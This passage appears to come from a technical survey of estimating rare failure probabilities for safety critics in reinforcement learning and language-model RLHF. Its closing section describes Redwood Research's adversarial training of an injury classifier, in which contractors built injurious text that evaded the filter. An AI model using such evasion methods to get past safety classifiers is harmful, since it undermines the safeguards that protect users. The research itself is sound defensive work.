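Castellano and colleagues also allow failures with probability up to μ in a simpler problem, where each action is like pulling the lever of a separate slot machine. The learner keeps a running score of how much better a machine's record fits a risk of μ than a lower risk of μ − ε. It discards the machine when the score reaches log(1/α), where α limits the chance of wrongly discarding a machine whose risk is at most μ − ε. With μ at 1%, ε at 0.5% and α at 5%, it discards each machine whose risk is above μ after at most about 1,540 tries on average. If μ is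 1 in 10,000 and ε is still half of μ, this bound rises to about 155,000 tries. Tolerating small risks thus brings back much of the sampling needed to estimate them. For tasks with many steps, the paper instead allows a fixed number of damaging events per run.

### Failures alone don't define safety

The all-unsafe solution also affects critics that estimate a probability. An undiscounted failure critic learns the value 1 from failures. Everywhere else, its training target is its own estimate for the next state, so training only makes neighbouring estimates agree. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere therefore has zero training error.

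The estimator needs some other source of information about what is safe. Outcome classifiers use runs that end without a failure. The fixed-horizon recursion assigns zero risk to a system that is still intact at the end of the horizon. Discounting provides this information less obviously, by slightly reducing the estimated risk at every step without a failure.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, make this explicit by estimating the probability of staying safe. Their agents have to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, so the state includes the agent's beliefs about which task it faces. In a failure state, the value V is 0. In any other state, their discounted equation for a fixed policy is

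V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × expected value of V(s′)

Each safe step adds a credit of 1 − γ. For a braked cart, this gives V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is V = 1. The value is 1 minus the discounted failure risk, so it has the same distortions.

An algorithm can also discard evidence of survival in the data. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach goals by using the states that occur later in each run as examples of what its actions can achieve. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) points out that when a failure cuts a run short, the standard method rescales the remaining states as if they were the whole future. An action that reaches the goal and then fails can therefore look as good as one that reaches it and stays safe. Accounting for the failure substantially improved survival and goal-reaching in environments where failures were common.

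### Adding success as a second ending

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, avoid the problem by giving each run two possible endings. They estimate the probability that a fixed policy reaches a target before it fails. The training target is

- 0 if the state is a failure
- 1 if the state is in the target set
- V(s′), the current estimate for the next state, otherwise.

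If every run is certain to end in one of these two ways, the equation has a unique solution without discounting. A cart that brakes forever before reaching its target would violate this condition, because neither a 0 nor a 1 would ever propagate back to its position. In the two-route example, if a delivery takes 1,000 steps on the risky route and the state records the agent's progress, the value at the start is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, which is the probability of completing the delivery.

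Fontanari and colleagues compared their method with one that assumes the worst disturbance within given bounds. In a simple one-dimensional problem, the system could not reach the target from any state outside it by the worst-case method, even though it usually would have under ordinary noise. In the first of two larger tests, a drone had to overtake another on the way to a gate. In the second, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had to reach a point 50 metres along a track without falling, despite random changes to its velocity.

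The evaluation ran the policy 4,000 times for each of 1,000 test states and counted a state as successful if its chance of success was clearly at least 99%. In the drone test, the new method missed fewer unsuccessful states and raised somewhat fewer false alarms. A stricter threshold reduced the worst-case method's misses but pushed its false alarms above 6%. On Hopper, the new method's median miss rate was about four percentage points lower, and it raised almost no false alarms. However, it took about eight and a half hours on Hopper, compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

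They also trained a version on Hopper without the target, using only falls, which is equivalent to SQRL without its discount. The network labelled every state unsafe, so a filter using it would have blocked every action. The labels were correct for the 74.6% of test states that were unsafe, but were false alarms for the 23.6% that were safe.

Fontanari and colleagues explain that only the failures pushed the network towards a definite value. Another possible explanation is that noise eventually makes Hopper fall from any state. Its probability of never falling would then be zero, and the network's output would be correct for an endless run. The test covered only falls within 500 steps. The failures-only critic was useless for that test, but the experiment doesn't show whether training had settled on a wrong solution to the equation or on one that was correct for an endless run.

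With the target restored, they used the estimate as a shield. When the predicted chance of success fell below 99%, a more cautious policy took over from a faster one. At the noise level used in training, this raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%. This is still below 99%, probably because the faster policy visited states that were rare in the training data.

### Paying only for arrival at a safe base

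To rule out failures after arrival, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, choose a target where a simple controller can keep the system safe forever. They call this the base set. Their safe-arrival value is 1 in the base set and 0 in a failure state. Anywhere else, it satisfies

Q(s, a) = β × Q(s′, a′)

where β is a discount factor and a′ is the policy's action in the next state. If the system first reaches the base after N safe steps, the value is β^N. If it fails first or never arrives, the value is 0.

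On the cart's track with the winch, let position 1 be the base and β be 0.9. The best values for positions 1 to 5 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0 and 0. Discounting gives the equation a unique solution. It doesn't move the boundary, because any state from which safe arrival is possible still has a positive value. If we remove the winch, positions 2 and 3 also get 0, although the brake would hold the cart there forever. The safe-arrival value is therefore the same for a safe state as for a failure if the system can't get back to the base from that state.

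Yun and colleagues use this value to train a backup policy, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the value being accurate. While the system runs, a model predicts where the backup policy would take the system, and the controller allows only actions that leave a safe route to the base. A poor backup policy shrinks the set of permitted states but doesn't cause the check to approve an unsafe one. The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model of the system.

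They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to follow a path without leaving its lane, and on a quadrotor flying a loop under a ceiling. Both reference paths were designed to cross the safety limits. They ran each method for 10,000 test episodes per task.

| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Sideways error | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
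| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The learned backup policy could recover from more states than the hand-designed one, which let the agent fly and drive closer to the limits. On the quadrotor, it recovered from 69.3% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 35.5% for the hand-designed policy. The high penalty did surprisingly well, and on the quadrotor it tracked the path more closely than the hand-designed backup. But it offered no guarantee, and the low-penalty results show that the outcome depended heavily on the size of the penalty. When the researchers removed the safety check from the trained quadrotor, none of its episodes were safe, so the check rather than the task policy was keeping it under the ceiling.

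### Where known safe states come from

An engineer with a model of the system can often construct a safe base near an equilibrium, a state in which the right constant control input keeps the system still or in steady motion. For the lane-keeping vehicle, the equilibrium was driving along the middle of the lane at 5 metres per second. Yun and colleagues choose a simple controller that corrects small deviations, then find a measure of deviation that keeps shrinking under that controller. The base consists of all states where this measure is below a chosen level, which must be low enough that the base contains no failure states and the controller never requires more force than the actuators can supply.

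Castellano and colleagues suggest using runs from a policy already known to be safe as a source of safe states when no model is available. A run without a failure from any other policy is weaker evidence, because it could have stopped just before one, for example with a car one metre from a wall. In some problems, the way a run ends provides the label, as recovery did in the hospital records used by Fatemi and colleagues.

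A mistake in the seed set can also spread. Suppose someone adds position 4 of the track to the set. If the data include the cart rolling from there off the end, the bootstrapped label contradicts the seed label. The network can't fit both, so the training loop never finishes, which at least reveals the mistake. If the data don't include that move, the network learns that position 4 is safe, and therefore that rolling down from position 3 is safe too. The error may then become apparent only when the agent goes off the end.

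## Loss functions, class imbalance and thresholds

SQRL fits a failure probability by squared error, while an outcome classifier fits one by cross-entropy. A perfect estimator would output the same number under either loss. Real networks can't fit every state exactly, and the loss determines how training trades errors in some states against errors in others. Someone still has to choose the score at which the system reacts, whatever the loss.

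### The same mistake under two losses

Suppose a state's true failure probability is p = 0.001 and the network outputs q = 0.00001, which is a hundred times too low. The excess loss is the expected loss at q minus the expected loss at p, the best possible output:

excess squared error = (p − q)²

excess cross-entropy = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the excess squared error is about 0.000001 and the excess cross-entropy is about 0.0036.

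The two numbers have different scales, so their ratio means little by itself. A fairer comparison is with the loss that remains when the estimate is perfect, which is 0.001 for squared error and 0.0079 for cross-entropy. The mistake raises the squared error by 0.1% and the cross-entropy by 46%. Estimating a risk of 0.5 as 0.501 adds almost the same squared error as missing 99% of a risk of 0.001. Under cross-entropy, missing the small risk adds about 1,800 times as much loss as the error at 0.5.

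Cross-entropy also depends on the direction of the error. If the true risk is 0.00001 and the estimate is 0.001, the excess cross-entropy is 0.0009, about a quarter of its value when the two numbers are swapped and the estimate is too low. The excess squared error is the same in both cases.

Choosing between squared error and cross-entropy does not add information about failures. A state with a risk of 0.001 has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 1,000 visits, in which case both losses favour an estimate of zero. With unlimited data and a separate table entry for every state, both would lead to the true risk. They can favour different estimates when the network cannot represent each state's risk exactly. For example, if it could output only 0.001 or 0.00001, squared error would favour 0.001 once the data contained at least one failure per 1,980 visits, while cross-entropy would favour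 it once they contained at least one per 4,650.

Cross-entropy and squared error can also differ in training speed. Networks that output probabilities usually end in a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose such a network predicts a failure probability of 0.00001 and a failure follows. The gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input is about 1 in size under cross-entropy but 0.00002 under squared error, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Under squared error, a failure therefore barely changes a network that had predicted a probability near 0. A squared-error critic with a linear output doesn't have this problem.

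### Log-loss in fitted Q-iteration

Cross-entropy also works when the target is a fraction rather than a yes-or-no label, so it can train a bootstrapped value function. Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with fitted Q-iteration in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Fitted Q-iteration uses the current Q-function to compute a target for each transition in a fixed dataset, fits a new Q-function to those targets, and repeats. They scaled the costs so that each run's total was between 0 and 1, and replaced squared error with cross-entropy, which they call log-loss.

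For small errors, the excess cross-entropy is roughly

(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p))

which is the squared error divided by twice the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Outcomes are least noisy when p is near 0 or 1, so cross-entropy gives the most weight to the states where a deviation is most informative. Let v* be the expected cost of the best policy and n the number of transitions. Ayoub and colleagues prove that the learned policy's cost exceeds v* by an amount that shrinks roughly like

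√(v*/n) + 1/n

instead of 1/√n, the usual rate for squared error. If the best policy almost never fails, a hundred times as much data can cut the excess cost a hundredfold instead of tenfold. An earlier counterexample shows that squared error can't achieve this in general.

The theorem assumes that the data cover every situation a policy might reach and that the candidate functions can represent every target. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 1/n term in its bound also includes a factor of 100 million. The bound explains why cross-entropy might help, but it is too loose to be useful for a dataset of ordinary size.

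In the first experiment, an underpowered car had 800 steps to reach a hilltop and received a penalty of 1 if it failed. The data came from random driving, and runs were selected so that each dataset contained 1, 5 or 30 successes among as many as 30,000 runs. With cross-entropy, a single success was enough to learn a nearly optimal policy, while squared error needed more successes and more data. Cross-entropy also needed fewer samples to learn to balance a pendulum for 3,000 steps. However, both losses used a sigmoid output, which makes squared error harder to minimise, and Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that their optimiser might not have found the minimum for squared error. Some of cross-entropy's advantage may therefore come from easier optimisation.

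Neither experiment tested rare failures. Success was rare in the car's data, and every run in the pendulum's data ended in a fall, typically after six steps. With deep networks on two Atari games, cross-entropy beat squared error in Seaquest and performed about the same in Asterix.

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) shows that the excess cross-entropy is at least twice the squared error of the estimate. A small excess cross-entropy therefore guarantees a small squared error, but the worked example shows that a small squared error does not guarantee a small excess cross-entropy. The paper also proves that learning the whole distribution of costs gives the faster rate whenever the costs vary little, even if they are high. Learning the whole distribution adds nothing for a yes-or-no failure, because the probability of failure already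 determines it.

The proofs in favour of cross-entropy don't show that it detects rare dangers better. Ayoub and colleagues (2025) argue that squared error gives too much weight to rare situations, because these hardly affect average reward. They construct a problem with one common situation and another that occurs with probability 1/n. With a probability of at least 18%, the cross-entropy estimate is wrong by one half in the rare situation, yet its average absolute error is still only of order 1/n. That is a good result for an agent meant to earn a high average reward, but a safety estimator needs to be accurate in the rare situation.

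### Predicting bins of return

In work on value functions, "classification" can mean predicting which range a return falls in, rather than whether a state is safe. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, divide the range of possible returns into bins and train the network to predict a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the probability-weighted average of the bin positions. Their preferred method, HL-Gauss, turns each numerical target into a small bell curve spread over about six neighbouring bins and trains the network with cross-entropy.

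The gains over squared error were large:

- about 30% on Atari games with networks built from several expert modules
- 40% on the word game Wordle
- 67% in peak performance on simulated robot grasping.

Keeping the bins but training with squared error brought no benefit, so the loss itself was responsible for most of the improvement.

Two further tests suggest smaller gains for safety critics. When Farebrother and colleagues removed the randomness from the Atari games, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage also disappeared when the network evaluated the fixed policy that had collected the data, as many safety critics do, instead of a policy that kept improving.

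Binning also leaves the objective unchanged. In the two-route example, an agent with perfect binned values still takes the risky route if the penalty is below 901. With a penalty of 1,000, about 50 bins would cover values from −1,000 to 110, so each would be about 22 wide, while the values of the two routes differ by only 1. The bins do separate the failure from ordinary outcomes at the step where it can happen, because the lowest bin receives a probability of 0.0001. One step earlier, HL-Gauss loses this separation because it bootstraps from the average value. C51, an older method, would keep it because it passes the whole distribution back.

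### Judging a value function as a classifier

A Q-function with inaccurate values can still choose good actions. Doubling every value, for instance, changes the training error but not which action scores highest. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) therefore evaluates Q-functions by how well they separate good actions from bad ones in recorded data. The paper considers tasks in which every episode ends in success or failure. An action is feasible if the best policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if no policy could.

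Let T be the length of an episode, ε the average chance per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and c the highest chance that bad luck ruins a feasible action. Then

probability of success ≥ 1 − T(ε + c)

If a delivery takes 1,000 steps on the risky route, with ε = 0 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 0.9, close to the true value of 0.905.

The difficulty is estimating ε, because only successful runs give certain labels: all their actions were feasible. Irpan and colleagues therefore treat actions from failed runs as unlabelled and calculate

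score = share of actions from successful runs above the threshold − share of all actions above the threshold

If 90% of actions from successful runs and 50% of all actions exceed the threshold, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The threshold is chosen separately for each Q-function to maximise its score, so that a Q-function whose values are all too high isn't at a disadvantage. A softer version uses average Q-values instead of the two percentages.

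A test of the scores used 15 models that controlled a real robot arm and whose grasping success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. Calculated from 4,000 recorded episodes, the thresholded score explained 81% of the variation in success and the softer version explained 91%. The ordinary bootstrapping error explained 17%, and models with larger errors tended to succeed more often. In simulation, an older measure based on differences between action values did better than either score, and in a random decision tree neither score explained more than 14% of the variation.

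This supports evaluating a safety critic on its decisions as well as its training error. But 40% of the recorded grasps succeeded, so both outcomes were common. The method also uses the data to set each threshold, whereas an operator has to set an alarm's threshold in advance.

### Correcting a score learned on balanced data

Engineers often train on a much higher proportion of failures than occurs naturally, as in the half-and-half batches of intrinsic fear. This gives the network frequent examples of danger, but repeating the same few failures doesn't add new ones. Bai and colleagues warn that repeating rare examples can cause overfitting, that discarding common ones loses information, and that the usual remedies for imbalance often produce many false alarms.

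Balancing also inflates the output. Let b be the true base rate, t the share of unsafe examples in training, and q the network's score. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a state is unsafe are the odds before seeing the state multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly the state indicates danger. Balancing changes the prior odds from b/(1 − b) to t/(1 − t) and leaves the factor alone, so we can swap the prior odds back:

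true odds = q/(1 − q) × b/(1 − b) × (1 − t)/t

For half-and-half data, the last term is 1, and the true probability is

p = bq / (bq + (1 − b)(1 − q))

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the scores convert as follows:

| Score on balanced data | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 |

Subtracting 9.21 from the sigmoid's input makes the same correction. Most of the useful distinctions lie between 0.99 and 1 on the balanced scale, where a small error in the score can make a 9% risk look like a 50% one.

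The correction is exact only if balancing changed nothing except the class proportions. If the extra failures came from adversarial traffic or an early, unsafe policy, they may look different from the failures the system will encounter, and a constant correction can't fix that. The engineer also needs to know the base rate after deployment, which changes if the estimator prevents failures.

### Calibration

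An estimator is calibrated if, for example, the states it scores at 1% fail 1% of the time. Minimising cross-entropy on unaltered data encourages calibration, but balancing the classes, discounting and deliberately overestimating risk all undo it. A common remedy is to fit a simple increasing curve from scores to observed failure rates, using separate data with the natural base rate.

Checking small probabilities takes a lot of data. Checking a predicted probability of 0.001 to within 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100,000 states with that score, or more if many of the states come from the same runs.

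A calibrated estimator can still fail to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. If the base rate is 0.0001, an estimator that outputs 0.0001 for every state is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm. An estimator can also distinguish states well but be poorly calibrated. This can happen when it is trained on balanced data and its outputs aren't corrected, because the correction changes every probability but not the order of the states.

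### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

Three numbers describe an alarm. Recall is the share of unsafe states that trigger it, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that trigger it, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. They are related by

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

If 100 of a million states are unsafe, an alarm with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 unsafe states but also goes off in 9,999 safe ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct. If 10% of states were unsafe, about 92% of its alarms would be correct. A test set with a high proportion of unsafe states can therefore make an alarm look far more precise than it will be in use.

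AUROC, which Chen and colleagues used to compare safety critics, can't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the scores of safe and unsafe states follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm with these error rates has an AUROC of 0.9995. Raising its threshold gives the following results at a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
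|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.04% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.0002% | 97% |

Real scores rarely follow bell curves this far into the tails, so the exact figures are only illustrative. But they show how much precision a detector can lose by gaining the last few points of recall.

Bai and colleagues trained on lunar-lander data with about 12,600 safe samples for each unsafe one. Their final model correctly identified 99.18% of unsafe samples and 99.06% of safe ones. If the test data were as imbalanced as the training data, only about one alarm in 120 was correct. For the walking robot, the rates were 93.09% and 91.66%, and the imbalance was even greater, so under the same assumption only about one alarm in 1,400 was correct. They also report an "AUC" of 0.7163 for the walker. This can't be the area under the ROC curve for the same data, because the two identification rates imply an area of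 at least 0.85. It may be the area under a precision-recall curve, or it may cover only samples that passed an earlier filter, so it is hard to tell how much a higher threshold would have helped.

A second check on every alarm can raise precision. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would raise precision from 1% to about 50% and lower recall only to 98%. But two networks trained on the same few failures are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

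### Choosing the threshold

Low precision is acceptable if false alarms are cheap enough. Suppose an intervention costs K, a failure costs L, and the intervention prevents the failure with probability e. Intervening is worthwhile if

p × e × L > K

so the threshold on the true probability is K/(eL). For interventions that always work, a failure 10,000 times as costly as an intervention gives a threshold of 0.0001. If they work only one time in five, the threshold rises to 0.0005.

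The alarm that is right 1% of the time goes off 10,098 times per million states and catches 99 dangers. If every intervention works, the alarm does more good than harm once a failure is more than about 102 times as harmful as an intervention. A fatal crash is easily that much worse than a brief slowdown, but a scratch is probably not that much worse than an emergency stop on a motorway. Each false alarm can also do more harm as their number grows, for example if operators start to ignore them.

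Using the usual threshold of 0.5 with a balanced classifier implies a judgement about how bad a failure is relative to an intervention. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 0.0001. If interventions always work, this threshold is right only when a failure is 10,000 times as bad as an intervention.

When people can't agree on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, an operator can set the number of alarms to what staff can review, or require a minimum recall. Verifying recall requires a lot of data. Even if an alarm catches every failure in a test, the test must include about 300 failures to show with 95% confidence that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of them in general. Collecting that many failures at the natural base rate takes about three million states.

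### What a recent hazard critic missed

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, measured these errors for a critic while their agent was using it to choose actions. They trained the critic on recorded data, with squared error, to predict a worst-moment value. The danger signal is −1 when no constraint is broken and 25 when one is, and a critic score above zero means unsafe. At each step the agent generates 16 candidate actions, discards those the critic scores as unsafe, and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among the rest. If none pass, it takes the one with the lowest danger score.

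They counted a step as unsafe if any violation followed in the same episode.

| Task | Unsafe steps passed as safe | Safe steps flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| SwimmerVelocity | No violations occurred | 20.3% |
| AntVelocity | No violations occurred | 9.2% |

Keswani and colleagues also report "precision" between 90% and 100%, by which they mean the share of "safe" verdicts that were right. Their figures imply that in the three tasks with violations, between 13% and 26% of steps were unsafe and only 26% to 47% of the critic's warnings were right. If the critic had the same error rates as in CarCircle but only 1 in 10,000 steps were unsafe, about one warning in 2,500 would be right.

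The error rates describe the critic and the policy together, because these outcome labels also depend on what the agent did next. A step is flagged only if all 16 candidate actions fail the critic's check. The CarCircle result is puzzling because the paper's main results list an average cost of zero for that task. The two tests may have used different runs.

The values −1 and 25 set a threshold. If an action causes a violation at the next step with probability p and is otherwise safe, its score is roughly −1 + 26p, ignoring the discount. The score is positive only if p is above about 4%, so even a perfectly trained critic would classify the risky route as safe, because its failure probability is 0.0001. For the critic to flag that route, the designer would have to replace 25 with about 10,000, and the network would again have to fit rare, very large targets.

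## Rare unsafe outputs in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the whole answer as an episode. The failure states are answers that a person or another model judges harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses this description to define the harmful reachability of a prompt, which is the probability that an answer sampled from the model, up to a given length, is harmful. This is the failure probability again, and a single refusal is little evidence about it. If one answer in 100 is harmful, a test that samples one answer will find no harm 99 times out of 100.

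A language model that has written nothing harmful yet can always stop, whereas a car one metre from a wall can't avoid the crash. Labelling partial answers by what the best policy would do next would therefore mark nearly all of them safe. It is more useful to estimate what a particular model will write if nobody intervenes, and models differ a great deal. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), only 3.5% of the prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of seven models drew one from all seven. A filter that uses only the prompt can't predict which model will answer it safely.

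### Why average reward tolerates rare harm

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model R learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the language model then trains to raise its average score without drifting too far from its original behaviour. The reward model assumes that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(R(A) − R(B))

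where σ is the sigmoid.

Suppose one way of answering scores 0.1 higher on average but produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. As in the two-route example, the harmful answer would have to score 1,000 lower to cancel the gain. But with a gap of only 10, the reward model already predicts that people will prefer the harmless answer 99.995% of the time, so further training on comparisons barely widens the gap. Training on the average score therefore favours the riskier way of answering, even if every annotator hates the harmful answer.

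### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave harm its own model. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. If a is the more harmful answer in a pair and b is the other, its loss is

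−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a × C(a)) − log σ(s_b × C(b))

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model to rank the answers. The other two are a classification loss that pushes harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Two harmful answers thus both get positive costs, with the worse one higher.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, which reduced harm much less effectively. They argue that the language model learns from the rankings which direction is safer, and from the labels when its output is unsafe. They used the classifier for reinforcement learning, not filtering, so the result doesn't show that classifiers make poor filters.

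Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the cost of every answer at or below zero. They considered this hard to guarantee by reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and enforced the limit with a Lagrangian multiplier. They compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, no fixed weight achieved as good a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness as the multiplier.

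After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. From the second round on, researchers added prompts that exposed the current model's weaknesses, so the improvement came from better data as well as the new objective. One answer in 41 was still harmful, but ordinary users would see fewer because many of the test prompts were chosen to provoke harm.

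### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety compensation", a flaw in the average-cost limit. If a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although half its answers are unsafe. A cost limit for robots counts a harmless step as zero, but negative costs in language models let an extremely cautious answer to one user offset a harmful answer to another.

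RePO replaces each cost C with the larger of C and 0, so safe answers earn no credit. In each training batch, answers with a cost of zero or less train the model only to be more helpful, while answers with a positive cost train it on reward minus λ times cost. The penalty weight λ rises with the average violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference pairs for safety and helpfulness, one after the other. An answer counts as safe if the cost model assigns it a cost of zero or less.

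| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

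When Safe RLHF was applied to Alpaca-7B, safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average cost. The average was far below zero, yet the same cost model rated more than 9% of answers unsafe. RePO cut that share to about 4% and scored higher for helpfulness. GPT-4's evaluations were much less favorable, partly because they covered a different mix of prompts. They are a better check, though, because the cost model had supplied the training signal.

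The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't quite isolate the effect of the rectified cost, though Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. RePO also adjusts λ differently, and the Alpaca comparison used a Safe RLHF model that other researchers had trained and released. The Llama results are cleaner because Peng and colleagues ran all three methods themselves.

RePO doesn't solve the problem of rare harmful answers. If one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 5, the average violation is 0.0005, so the multiplier λ barely rises. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, λ doesn't fall between violations. But the model still has to produce the harmful answer during training, and the cost model has to detect it.

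*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to images, still adjusts its multiplier according to a moving average of cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two replacements for the average-cost limit: HC-RLHF, which uses a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes training that judges the model's output instead of making it refuse certain prompts. It scores helpfulness only for safe answers, so, as in RePO, helpfulness cannot offset harm. In controlled experiments, this training was as safe as refusal training or safer in most categories, and its safe answers were more helpful.

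### Keeping catastrophes out of the average

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) argues for measuring the worst failures separately. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. He judges a learning algorithm by the probability of a catastrophe and by the total reward if none occurs, so earning more reward does not improve the first measure.

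*Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* gives a mathematical reason for the separation. Standard online learning guarantees limit how much reward the learner loses compared with a good policy, but this limit often grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a catastrophe scores −10,000, such a guarantee is about 10,000 times weaker than it would be with ordinary rewards alone.

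Christiano assumes that an oracle, such as a careful human reviewer, can judge during training whether any record of behaviour is catastrophic, even if the events in it never happened. The agent can't consult the oracle while acting. Before each real episode, the developer searches for situations in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, adds a record of each one to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats the search until no more are found. The penalty can be this small because the agent keeps training on each catastrophe until it no longer causes it, however rarely the situation arises naturally. Like importance sampling, the procedure changes how often the learner sees failures, but it does not try to preserve their true frequency.

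A complete search would take exponentially long, so Christiano suggested training an adversary to look for catastrophes instead. He thought this approach had serious problems and couldn't work on its own. He also assumed that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objected that this assumption fails if the oracle judges only outcomes, because some environment could produce the bad outcome regardless of the agent's actions. The oracle would instead have to judge whether the agent's decision was bad given what the agent could know.

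### A classifier for injurious text

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Ziegler explained the motivation in an AXRP interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022): a thorough check takes too many resources to run on everything a deployed system does, so the system itself has to be right nearly every time.

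The task was to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one sentence in which no character was injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a separate classifier rejected those it scored as injurious. The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, counting "unsure" labels as injurious and repeating injurious examples up to five times to offset their rarity. Contractors then wrote injurious passages, by hand or with an editing tool, that earlier classifiers missed. The team added these passages and automatic paraphrases to the training data over three further rounds.

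They set the threshold as low as they could without noticeably harming the quality of the stories. The final classifier rejected any sentence with a score above 0.18%. On 100,033 new passages, it missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones. It also rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms were right. That was acceptable because the generator simply wrote another sentence after a false alarm. Human raters preferred the filtered text to the unfiltered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

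The adversarial rounds made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The first classifier had also missed two injurious passages, and two misses are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The adversarial rounds did make failures harder to find on purpose. Contractors using the editing tool took 26 minutes on average to find one in the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes for the first.

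Ziegler, writing as dmz, judged the project much less favourably a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injurious sentence as far as it could tell, but the project "fell well short of that target". The system still failed on random samples, and a colleague took only about 40 minutes to construct a blatant example in which a character dies violently, which the classifier scored at 0.10%. The team regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

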